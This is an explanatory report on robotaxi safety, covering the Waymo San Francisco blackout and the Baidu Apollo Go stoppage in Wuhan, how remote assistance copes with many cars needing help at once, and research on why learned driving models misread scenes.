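California requires companies with permits to test automated vehicles to report each time a safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or other concern. These reports exclude systems below Level 3 and any driving outside the state (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*, 2026). Wayve was not on the California DMV's (2026) October list of companies with permits to test with a safety driver. It announced its San Francisco tests as trials of a driver-assistance system, according to CarSifu's *SoftBank-backed Wayve begins AI test drives in San Francisco*.

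The kind of data missing here is available for some other developers. Nuro, another of Uber's partners, averaged 646 miles between disengagements in 2025, down from 2,044 the year before, according to Consumer Watchdog. The DMV warns that these numbers are not designed for comparing companies, because safety drivers may follow different rules about when to take over and may test on roads of different difficulty.

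That objection matters less for comparisons within one company. Wayve could publish its intervention rate in London alongside the rate in the 219 cities where it had no data, using the same model, similar roads and the same rules for taking over. It could also state how many interventions involved a flagger, a closed road or another unusual scene. Without those figures or a crash rate for the tour, outsiders can tell that Wayve's model drives in unfamiliar cities, but not how much worse it drives there or whether it could drive there without a human ready to take over.

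## What does a driverless car do when it does not know what to do?

When a driverless car's software can't interpret a scene, the car usually slows down or stops and sends a question to a person in an operations centre. If no usable answer arrives, the car should stop in a minimal risk condition. This works well for one car on a quiet street, but it worked badly in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut led many Waymo cars to request help on the same evening. It worked badly again in Wuhan in March 2026, when about a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in traffic, reportedly because they had lost contact with the company's servers.

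### From a question to a stop

A driverless car normally tries to handle a problem itself before it asks remote staff for help. For example, Waymo designed its cars to treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, so the car stops and then crosses when its turn comes. If the software isn't confident enough to go, it asks remote staff to confirm that crossing is safe, and the car waits for the reply. Waymo says the software can reject their advice, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Several companies also told the senator that a car unable to reach remote staff in time will go to a "minimal risk condition", which typically means stopping at the side of the road.

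The car does none of this unless its software registers a problem. In August 2025 an Apollo Go car carrying a passenger fell into a construction pit in Chongqing, according to Reuters in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). No injuries were reported. Reuters gives no cause, so the car may have missed the pit, misread a barrier or detected the danger too late.

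### What remote staff can do

Waymo's remote agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", the company said in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). They work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only a separate Event Response Team in the US, which deals with crashes and safety incidents, can move a stopped car. Tesla told Markey's office that its staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. This could clear a blocked lane, but it depends much more on a good connection than Waymo's approach does.

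Advice can also be wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. All seven companies that Markey questioned said their cars would ignore dangerous guidance. A car's software can reject advice that would cause a collision, but a car that requested help because it couldn't interpret a bus's signals has little basis for rejecting a wrong interpretation of them.

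Markey's office is especially critical of Waymo's overseas agents, who make up half of its remote workforce and need a local driving licence but not an American one. This concern is reasonable in novel situations, because an agent may have to interpret a police signal or temporary sign that differs between countries. The office also objects to connection delays, which average 250 milliseconds one way for Waymo's overseas agents and 150 for those in the US. These delays seem less important. A car moving at 25 miles per hour travels about 2.8 metres in 250 milliseconds, but a car waiting at a dark signal is stationary, so the time it waits for an agent to become free matters far more.

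### How often do the cars need help?

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars need assistance, but Waymo has published its staffing. As of 17 February 2026, it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, including the Event Response Team, for 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week (Waymo, 2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars. The ratio may have changed since then, because Waymo's November recalls covered 4,488 cars.

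These figures give a rough upper limit on the request rate. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles of driving every hour, or 340 for each agent on duty. If a request takes an agent one minute on average, the agents could handle at most one request for every six miles of driving. The real rate is presumably much lower, since long queues would form on ordinary days if agents were busy every minute.

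Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. This seems right. A car that often requests help and gets it promptly may be safer than one that rarely requests help because it rarely detects its own mistakes. But the arrangement also has to work when many cars need help at the same time.

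### San Francisco's dark signals

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, describe what happened next. One is from Waymo (2026), and the other is the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency's *Reply Comments* (2026), which also gives the views of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

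| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects some dark signals |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo begins returning cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation start to far exceed their usual volume |
| 5:14 pm | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
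| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, as a precaution. When the requests surged, the agents fell behind and some cars waited at intersections for an answer.

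During the outage, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car couldn't proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026) and SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, both reported this as about 1,500 stalled cars, but one car could stop several times. Waymo points out that some stops were unrelated to dark signals. More than 96 per cent of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In most of the other cases, Waymo's roadside crews or tow trucks had to fetch the car.

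A two-minute stop may be only a nuisance, but some stops lasted far longer. One stopped Waymo car delayed a city transit vehicle by 41 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already receiving about 40 per cent more emergency calls than on an average day.

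Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The 7,000 crossings support that view, since the cars could evidently handle most dark signals. But the rule that made a car wait at the intersection was part of its software. And the car at the substation was blocking traffic more than two and a half hours before requests surged, at a time when Waymo says its cars had no notable problems with dark signals. The backlog probably explains most of the disruption, but not all.

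### Why enough help on average can be too little

Remote assistance depends on cars needing help at different times. Suppose 800 cars each send one request an hour, which is about 13 a minute in total, and the staff can answer 40 a minute. If the cars run into trouble independently, more than 25 requests will rarely arrive in a minute, so the service appears to have more than enough staff.

A power cut affects all the cars together. If each car now sends a request after every five minutes of driving, the staff would need to answer 160 a minute, four times as many as they can. A queue forms and the average wait settles at about

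W = N / C − T

where N is the number of cars, C is the number of answers per minute, and T is how many minutes a car drives between one answer and its next request. The wait is 800 / 40 − 5, or 15 minutes, so the average car stands still for three-quarters of the time. Doubling the staff would cut the wait to five minutes. These inputs are invented, because Waymo has not published the real ones, but they show how a team with ample spare capacity on a normal day can fail within minutes.

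Waymo's changes since the power cut affect all three quantities. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they request confirmation less often and T increases. Automatic alerts about sudden increases in dark-signal requests should let Waymo react sooner, for example by withdrawing cars to lower N. Waymo also told city supervisors that it had improved staffing for major incidents, which would raise C, but it couldn't say how many people it had added.

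Fewer confirmation requests also mean that humans check fewer of the car's decisions. Police directed traffic at some intersections during the outage, and a car that treats every dark signal as an ordinary four-way stop might cross against an officer's instructions. Waymo's November recall over officers directing traffic suggests this risk is real.

The simple formula also leaves out the cars' effects on one another. Smith noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stopped cars were blocking other Waymo cars. A blocked car can't move even after an agent answers its request, so agents need to help the car at the front of the line first. A system that handles each request separately could answer many of them without clearing the road. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had created a kind of triage for problems, but according to SFCTA, it declined to disclose how long its cars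 had obstructed traffic.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, want operators to meet additional permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Cummings also wants the federal government to require backup remote operations, and the SFMTA has asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet. Such rules make sense because a fifteen-minute wait that does little harm in a city with ten robotaxis can obstruct whole districts in a city with a thousand. California has already decided that, from 1 July 2026, first responders must be able to reach a human at the operator within 30 seconds.

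### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

Driverless cars in Wuhan stopped in traffic without anything unusual on the road to cause it. At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, police began receiving reports of Apollo Go cars blocking traffic, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), reports that 80 to 100 cars stopped, some of them on the city's Second and Third Ring Roads, where drivers behind couldn't always avoid them and several rear-end collisions followed. Police reported no injuries.

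One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road when the car stopped abruptly. In Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026), Lu describes calling customer service repeatedly without getting an answer. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". Lu could have opened the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. The car pulled off the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded, and the 20-minute journey took nearly two hours.

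One other passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within about fifteen seconds, then got out and walked away, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). The system kept hanging up on another, who called customer service more than twenty times before anyone answered.

凤凰网科技 reports that the cars lost communication with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication failure more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped together. This is the best available explanation, but it isn't an official finding. Wuhan police gave only a preliminary judgement of "system failure", and the city's transport bureau said on 2 April that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. By early September Baidu still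 had not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed. 虎嗅网's late-November account of the stoppage, *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026), cites no official conclusion.

If the explanation is right, the backups inside each car were of little use. Baidu advertises a backup for the car's network connection, which protects against a broken modem or a weak signal. It can't protect against a failure at the other end. Suppose a car has two independent links, each of which is down with probability p, and all the cars depend on the same servers, which are down with probability q. The chance that a car has no contact is then roughly

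p² + q

If p is one in a thousand and q is one in ten thousand, server failures cause about 99 per cent of the lost contact. They also cut off every car at once, so a rule that would normally strand one car in a lane can strand a hundred.

### The Chinese response

In April, China suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The freeze applied to the whole industry, including Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide. Companies couldn't add cars, start new tests or expand to more cities, as Gioino (2026) explains in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*. The freeze lasted until July, when China was authorizing robotaxis again, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026).

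A draft of a mandatory national standard was completed for final approval on 16 June. According to 凤凰网科技, when the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails, the driving system must carry out a reasonable control strategy using only onboard equipment, and may not leave the problem to remote staff. The principle is sensible, but its effect will depend on what counts as "reasonable", since a car that loses its connection and stops in a lane has also acted without remote help.

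It is less clear whether Wuhan's service has resumed. Baidu stopped taking bookings throughout the city on 1 April. On 3 August 凤凰网科技 reported that people could again book rides in three districts: the Economic and Technological Development Zone, Caidian and Hanyang. Users completed trips in the development zone, but some in Caidian waited a long time without getting a car. In November, local authorities told residents that Apollo Go was running road tests in the development zone to prepare for a phased return of commercial service. The August rides may have been a limited trial, or Baidu may have scaled the service back again. The robotaxi update in Baidu's third-quarter results did not mention Wuhan, although the city had been the company's main showcase for driverless taxis.

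### When is it safe to stop?

The harm a stopped car causes depends on where it is and how long it stays there. A rough way to write this is

harm from stopping = A + h × t

where A is the immediate risk, mainly of a collision from behind, h is the harm the car causes per minute by standing there, and t is the number of minutes before it moves. At the kerb of a quiet street, both A and h are small. On an elevated ring road, A is large from the first second. On a narrow street near a fire, A may be almost nothing while h becomes very large as soon as an ambulance or fire engine needs to get through.

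A car's software can estimate the first two from the map and the traffic, but t depends on whether anyone is coming to help. Waiting in the lane does little harm if an agent normally answers within seconds, but it is a much worse choice when the queue is fifteen minutes long or the connection is lost. A car should treat a slow or missing reply as a reason to get out of the way before it stops for longer.

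Both incidents suggest that many of the cars could have pulled over. Lu's car eventually left the carriageway, so it could still move and had somewhere to go, though staff may have helped it. Zhu argued that the cars should ideally have pulled over instead of stopping in active lanes. In San Francisco, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park once it suspended the service, so it considered this possible during the blackout. Parking them two hours earlier would probably have prevented much of the obstruction. Suspending rides didn't clear the streets immediately, perhaps because the cars still had to cross dark intersections to reach a parking place.

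The right response depends on whether the car can still interpret the road, so a single rule for both cases will be wrong in one of them. A car that has lost its connection on an ordinary road can usually drive on slowly to the next exit or lay-by. A car facing deep water, or a pit like the one in Chongqing, should stop immediately, even in a lane, because moving is the main danger.

Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, wants the SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. Without one, a company could count almost any stop as a safe outcome. If a car just pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, Smith argues, the system is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4, because it relies on a person to complete the task. The standard would need an exception for breakdowns, since a car with a failed motor has to stop where it is,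 even with a human driver.

Even one badly placed car can do serious harm. In March 2026, the day before San Francisco's hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. San Francisco's fire department says its crews first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If staff can't move the car remotely, the crew may have to drive it away. The city's emergency and fire departments want Waymo's software to use their "avoid the area" notices directly, so that cars stay away from such scenes. Waymo did not commit to this at the hearing.

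A large earthquake would be the most difficult test, because it could cut power and mobile networks while filling the streets with debris. The December power cut knocked out some cellular service, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). After an earthquake, a car might be unable to get remote help or interpret the road ahead, so it could not rely on waiting for advice or driving to the next exit. The SFMTA wants companies to plan with local agencies for such emergencies and rehearse the plans, on the road where necessary. Rehearsals could at least show how many cars can leave evacuation and ambulance routes without remote help.

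## Why do learned driving models fail when they misread a scene?

A learned model often misreads a scene without detecting the error, so the car neither stops nor requests help. This can happen for several reasons. The model's small errors can move the car into positions that don't appear in the recorded driving it was trained on. The model may have learned to react to something that accompanied the right action but wasn't the reason for it. Its input may lack the information needed to choose the right action. Its confidence may also stay high when the input is unfamiliar.

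### Small errors that grow

When a model trained by imitation drives by itself, its steering errors tend to compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyze how much this can worsen performance.

Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability e at each step, measured on the human recordings. If no mistake led to another, a drive of T steps would contain eT mistakes on average. But a single mistake can put the car somewhere the recordings don't cover, and in the worst case the model then gets every remaining step wrong. If each step can cost at most 1, the limit on the cost beyond the human driver's is

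extra cost ≤ eT²

With e = 0.001 and T = 100 (ten seconds at ten decisions a second), eT is 0.1 and eT² is 10. A model that seems likely to make one mistake every ten drives could therefore make up to ten per drive.

The bound is a little loose. Even if every step after the first mistake is also wrong, a drive averages about 4.9 mistakes, because a first mistake near the end leaves few steps for more. That average is still nearly fifty times 0.1, and doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples it.

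Real driving is usually more forgiving because the car can correct small errors. Ross and colleagues also give a bound for this case:

extra cost ≤ u × e′ × T

Here e′ is the model's error rate in the positions it reaches by itself, and u is the most harm that one wrong action can do if an expert takes over immediately afterwards. u is small when a car drifts ten centimetres within its lane, but it can be large when the car has driven between two cones into a closed freeway lane, because there may be no easy way back.

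Errors can also grow faster than T². *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) is a theoretical paper on continuous control, which includes steering. It describes problems in which a model's errors grow exponentially once the model is in control. Its remedies are to have the model commit to several actions at a time and to collect more varied training data.

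### Failing an ordinary turn

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, collected 269 junction turns from three simulators that reconstruct recorded streets. On NAVSIM, an open-loop test, four leading models planned 86 to 95 per cent of turns successfully. When the same models controlled the car in the simulators, they completed 9 to 68 per cent, depending on the model and the simulator. The recorded human drives passed 88 to 100 per cent.

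In one simulator, the researchers started each turn from eight slightly different positions. A model often passed from some positions and failed from others, even though the drives looked alike until the car entered the junction. Rotating the car by 4 degrees as it entered made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Moving it 5 centimetres sideways caused a failure in only 1 of 176 runs.

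The researchers also corrected each plan in 71 failed turns by the car's heading error, which was typically under two degrees. This rescued 36 of the turns, while corrections of the same size in a random direction rescued 3.

Tests of one model measured something close to the difference between e and e′. When the model planned from the human driver's positions inside a junction, its path strayed more than a metre from the human's in 2 to 3 per cent of frames, compared with 12 per cent when it planned from positions it had reached itself.

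A model's own errors can make an ordinary turn a novel situation. Misreading a scene can have a much larger effect than a four-degree rotation, for example if the car swerves away from a cone it detected late.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The model drives, and an expert supplies the right action for each position it reaches. Engineers add these examples to the training set, retrain the model and repeat. This teaches the model what to do after its own mistakes. Under certain assumptions, the extra error grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, instead of T².

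The expert can be another model. Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026), in *OPTED*, trained one by reinforcement learning in a simulator that gave it the exact positions of lanes and vehicles. It then labelled the drives of two camera-based models, LTFv6 and VaVAM. For comparison, the researchers gave the same models extra imitation training on human drives:

| Model | Extra training | Path error over 3 s | Closed-loop score |
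|---|---|---|---|
| LTFv6 | None | 4.34 m | 26.5 |
| LTFv6 | Imitating human drives | 0.60 m | 12.8 |
| LTFv6 | Expert labels on its own drives | 1.67 m | 41.8 |
| VaVAM | None | 6.78 m | 3.9 |
| VaVAM | Imitating human drives | 4.43 m | 25.2 |
| VaVAM | Expert labels on its own drives | 6.20 m | 37.1 |

A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from the route. Imitation gave LTFv6 by far its most humanlike paths but halved its driving score. Imitation helped VaVAM, partly by adapting the model to the simulator's images, but training on the model's own drives helped more.

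In *CoReVLA* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a human expert wearing a virtual-reality headset took over when the driving model got into trouble, and training then favoured the expert's action over the model's. The trained model succeeded on 50 per cent of Bench2Drive's routes, 15 points more than the best earlier method in the paper's comparison, though newer models have since done better.

This kind of training has limits. Gao and colleagues used it to teach openpilot's lane-keeping model to turn, and its pass rate in one simulator rose from 19 to 76 per cent, though part of that gain came from an earlier stage of ordinary imitation. They then pushed the car off its line and trained the model on the recoveries. The model recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a model trained equally long without the new data, but it was no better at completing turns when driving by itself.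 Practice with artificial errors evidently didn't help with the errors the model makes naturally.

DAgger also needs training drives that include the scene and an expert who knows the right action. A model that has never driven in a simulated traffic break gets no corrections for what it would do there.

### Learning the wrong cue

A driving model can learn what usually accompanies an action instead of what justifies it, an error researchers call causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, which compares two models trained on the same camera images. One model sees the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other model's images have the dashboard covered.

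The model with the extra information can predict braking almost perfectly by copying the light, without learning about pedestrians. On the road it fails to brake for them, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking.

A model trained by imitation learns P(brake | light on), which is close to 1 in the recordings. Safe driving depends on P(brake | do(light on)), the chance that a driver would brake if someone switched the light on by hand, which is no higher than the usual chance of braking. The recordings can't be used to distinguish these probabilities because nobody in them switched the light on by hand.

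De Haan and colleagues also reproduced results from an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A model that received the car's past path predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't. But when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other model did, needed 2.94 interventions instead of 1.30, and had 6.49 collisions instead of 3.38, though these numbers varied widely.

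The car's own speed can be a similar shortcut. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, using no camera images, only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and route command. Its average path error was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 0.46 for UniAD, two well-known camera-based models that also received the car's motion. The car drives straight in about 74 per cent of the recordings, and in those its current motion predicts the next few seconds well.

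Blanking VAD's cameras made its planned paths only slightly worse, but giving it a false speed of 100 metres per second made them absurd. The cameras did help in a way that path error barely measured. The small network's paths hit the edge of the road in 2.93 per cent of cases, compared with 1.59 per cent for UniAD.

This was partly a weakness of the test, and Manalu and colleagues' experiments with vision-language-action models showed that some newer models depend much more on their cameras. But a model can use the image and still react to the wrong part of it.

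Oh and Lee (2026) examined this in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, using videos of accidents. They trained five vision-language models to consider what would have prevented an accident before deciding whether to stop, slow down or keep going. One model's accuracy rose from 21.7 to 45.7 per cent on scenes where it should have stopped, but fell from 59.3 to 45.1 per cent on scenes where it should have kept going. It had become more cautious, but not much better at telling the scenes apart.

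Oh and Lee then masked objects in the videos. People changed their decisions only when the masked object had caused the accident, but the models changed theirs about as often when the object was irrelevant. These models had between one and seven billion parameters and chose from three actions, so the result may not hold for larger driving models.

### Can engineers remove false cues?

One remedy is to randomly hide the car's past motion during training so that the model can't depend on it. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists this among earlier methods, alongside closed-loop reinforcement learning. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) processes the scene and the car's motion in separate branches so that speed can't dominate from the start.

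*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) argues that each known case has needed its own fix or costly labelling by an expert, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works on another. It also analyses a robot-control design in which a model can solve the imitation problem exactly by copying an input, so more data would not remove the shortcut.

The same paper notes that some researchers reject the term "causal confusion" and blame the feedback between a model's actions and its later input. Letting the model drive during training helps under either explanation. A model that waits for the brake light before braking will soon fail to stop, and the expert's correction weakens the false link between the light and braking.

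If a driving model has learned to respond to a cue instead of the real reason for an action, correcting it needs training scenes where the two call for different actions. A traffic break is one such scene, but training data rarely include it.

### Facts that the image doesn't contain

Even a model that reacts to the right things may lack the fact it needs. Cones may close a lane, protect fresh paint or be left over from work that ended yesterday. An officer's raised hand may be meant for the car or for the cyclist beside it. If x is the image, a the action and z the missing fact, the best that imitation can learn is an average over the possibilities:

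P(a | x) = Σ P(a | x, z) × P(z | x)

Suppose that in 90 per cent of recordings with a certain arrangement of cones, the roadwork was over and drivers stayed in their lane, but in the other 10 per cent they had to leave it. A model that always chooses the more common action will be wrong one time in ten, and more images of the same arrangement won't help. A model that averages the two paths could do worse and steer into the cones.

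The human driver in a training recording may have acted on a sign read a kilometre earlier or on the sound of a siren. If the model's input leaves out the sign or the sound, training still pushes the model to reproduce the driver's decision, but the model can only guess when to do so.

Da Col and colleagues found that VaVAM planned paths for a slower car when driving at highway speed. The model doesn't receive the car's speed, and fewer than 1 per cent of the scenes in the main datasets used to train its planning exceeded 50 kilometres per hour, compared with 22 per cent in the test. The controller that follows the plan turned the implied braking into swerves, and the car left the road. Limiting the combined force of braking and steering raised the trained model's score from 37.1 to 50.6, but made almost no difference to NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, which does receive the speed.

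Speed can therefore be a misleading shortcut and also a fact the model needs. Engineers can't cure causal confusion simply by withholding information.

An officer's intention is harder to supply because no sensor measures it. Human drivers infer it from what the officer did a moment ago, where the patrol car is parked and what police generally do at a crash. To do the same, a car would need a long enough memory, some general knowledge and outside information such as closure notices. Too short a memory may have been the problem when a Waymo taxi lost sight of an officer.

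*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes using a vision-language model to watch for anomalies and supply some of that knowledge. The paper contrasts it with a conventional detector, which marks unusual texture in single frames but can't use motion or interpret the texture. The vision-language model names the hazard and recommends an action. But the comparison used pictures of damaged roads, which can be understood without judging anyone's intentions.

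A more direct test would use pairs of recordings that end with the same few seconds of video. Before those seconds, the officer waves the car on in one recording and tells it to wait in the other. A model whose memory covers only those last seconds must treat both the same way, however well it was trained.

### High confidence on unfamiliar input

These failures would be less dangerous if a model's confidence dropped whenever it was likely to be wrong. A network that classifies objects usually gives each known category a score f and converts the scores into probabilities:

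pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σ exp(fⱼ)

The probabilities a network assigns to its categories must add up to 1, and there is usually no category for "none of these". *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a lidar network labelling an armchair in the road as part of the road surface.

Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs whose anomaly score is above a threshold. One common anomaly score is entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is high when the model spreads probability over many categories. Another is energy, −log Σ exp(fᵢ), which is high when the model gives every category a low raw score fᵢ.

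Suppose the network scores one object 9, 2 and 1 for three categories, and another object 2, −5 and −6. Both get the same probabilities, with about 99.9 per cent for the top category, so their entropy is the same. Their energies are about −9 and −2, and the second object's higher energy shows that it matches all three categories only weakly.

Engineers can also train a detector on artificial anomalies. Li and colleagues raised random patches of road surface in recorded lidar scans and labelled them as unknown, so that the network would learn to flag odd shapes without memorizing particular objects.

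### How well does detection work on driving data?

Camera-based detectors do very well on the usual tests. *LARAD* (2026) reports results on SegmentMeIfYouCan (SMIYC), a standard set of images with strange objects on roads. Lidar tests are newer and harder. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) released real lidar and camera recordings with unexpected objects, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports results on these recordings for an ensemble (a group of separately trained networks). In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) added night, rain and snow, with objects such as ladders and shopping carts.

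| Detector | Test | False alarms when catching 95% | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LARAD* | SMIYC, camera | 2.5% | 96.6% |
| Ensemble | STU validation set, lidar | 37.3% | 6.9% |
| LIDO | DriveOSS, lidar | 32.7% | 4.4% |

The false-alarm column gives the share of ordinary pixels or lidar points that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of the unknown ones. Average precision is the share of flagged pixels or points that are unknown, averaged over different thresholds.

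LIDO had the lowest false-alarm rate of the methods Yan and colleagues tested. Given a random unknown point and a random ordinary one, it ranks the unknown point higher about 92 per cent of the time. But unknown points are so scarce that most of the points it flags can still be ordinary. The DriveOSS test scans contain about 300 unknown points each on average. If a scan also has 100,000 ordinary points, catching 95 per cent of the unknown ones means flagging about 290 points correctly and 33,000 wrongly, so a car could not drive if it braked for every flagged point.

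A real system could reduce false alarms by grouping points into objects and comparing several scans, but DriveOSS doesn't test this. Methods are also improving quickly. Li and colleagues reached an average precision of 61.3 per cent on STU's test set, more than ten times the previous best.

The camera results may overstate performance. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) reports that standard tests score only the road area, which can hide false alarms elsewhere in the image. Adding cameras to lidar also does not always improve accuracy. In one of Yan and colleagues' comparisons, it raised accuracy on known categories by 13.5 points in familiar scenes but lowered it by 2.7 points in scenes with unknown objects.

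### Using disagreement as a warning

Ensembles can also measure uncertainty about the plan itself. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained several networks to estimate how likely an expert driver would be to choose a given path. Their warning signal is the variance of the networks' log-probabilities for that path:

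u(y) = Var[log qₖ(y | x)]

Here y is the path, x is the scene, and qₖ is the probability from network k. The networks should agree on familiar scenes because they have learned from similar examples, but they may disagree on unfamiliar ones because nothing in the data forces them to agree.

Suppose three networks give a swerve log-probabilities of −1, −2 and −12, and give slowing down −4, −4 and −5. Two of the three score the swerve higher, but the variance of its scores is about 25, compared with 0.2 for slowing down. Filos and colleagues' most cautious method judges each path by its lowest score and chooses the path where that score is highest, which here is slowing down. On nuScenes recordings from Boston, its average path error was 3.29 metres, compared with 3.64 for a method that uses one network. Another version requests help from a human driver when the uncertainty is too high.

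*Mimir* (2025) notes that the method requires engineers to train several models, which makes deployment much more expensive. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) samples many possible paths and measures uncertainty by the spread between them, but a simple rule based on this uncertainty raised the driving score in simulation by only 1.7 per cent.

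Disagreement between the networks is also a poor warning when the training data clearly favor the wrong action. If every network has learned from thousands of examples that drivers pass slow cars, all of them may confidently choose to pass the patrol car in a traffic break. An anomaly detector would find nothing unfamiliar in that scene either.

Vision-language models aren't yet a dependable alternative. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen et al., 2026) tested whether the confidence of five models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. Scores for this ranged from 49.0 to 56.6 on questions from French driving-theory tests with clear images, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, and Alpamayo 1.5 scored highest. On questions about objects in nuScenes scenes, the other four models scored between 61.6 and 67.0, but Alpamayo scored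 only 51.7.

The test used one measure of confidence and evaluated question answering rather than driving. Still, a car that asked for help whenever this measure was low would often ask when it had interpreted the scene correctly and fail to ask when it hadn't.

Even a good uncertainty estimate is useful only if it affects the plan. *SUPER-AD* (2025) argues that planners cannot recognize or compensate for uncertain perception, and proposes giving them a map of where perception is uncertain. Engineers then have to decide how cautious the car should be. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that an overcautious monitor can freeze the car, while a permissive one filters out little. It also warns that uncertainty estimates can become unreliable under distribution shift, when they matter most.

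### Does "understanding" explain anything more?

People often say that a car failed because it didn't understand the scene. This does more than restate the failure if understanding means having an internal model of who is doing what and why, which the system can use to predict what would happen if something changed. For a traffic break, such a model would represent the patrol car as holding traffic back to protect people ahead, and imply that drivers can pass once the lights go off.

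One view is that driving networks have no model of this kind. They have learned to match input patterns to paths, and they drive well in ordinary traffic because their training covers those patterns thoroughly. Another view is that they have an incomplete model, which might represent lanes, vehicles and motion but not the authority of the police. Both views predict that the car may try to pass in a traffic break, so that failure alone doesn't show which is right.

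One way to tell them apart is to supply the missing fact, for example by adding text saying that police are holding back all lanes. If the system's model of the scene was merely incomplete, the system should then plan to stay behind. Manalu and colleagues' experiments suggest that most current driving models would respond weakly to such text, but a poor connection between the text and the planned path could cause that weak response.

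Another test is whether training on one kind of scene improves driving in others. If training on officers at intersections also improved driving in traffic breaks, the system would probably have some general representation of police authority. If every kind of scene needed its own examples, that would suggest the system has only learned separate patterns. Waymo's trouble with closed lanes after its June update fits the second result better, though outsiders don't know how the update changed the model.

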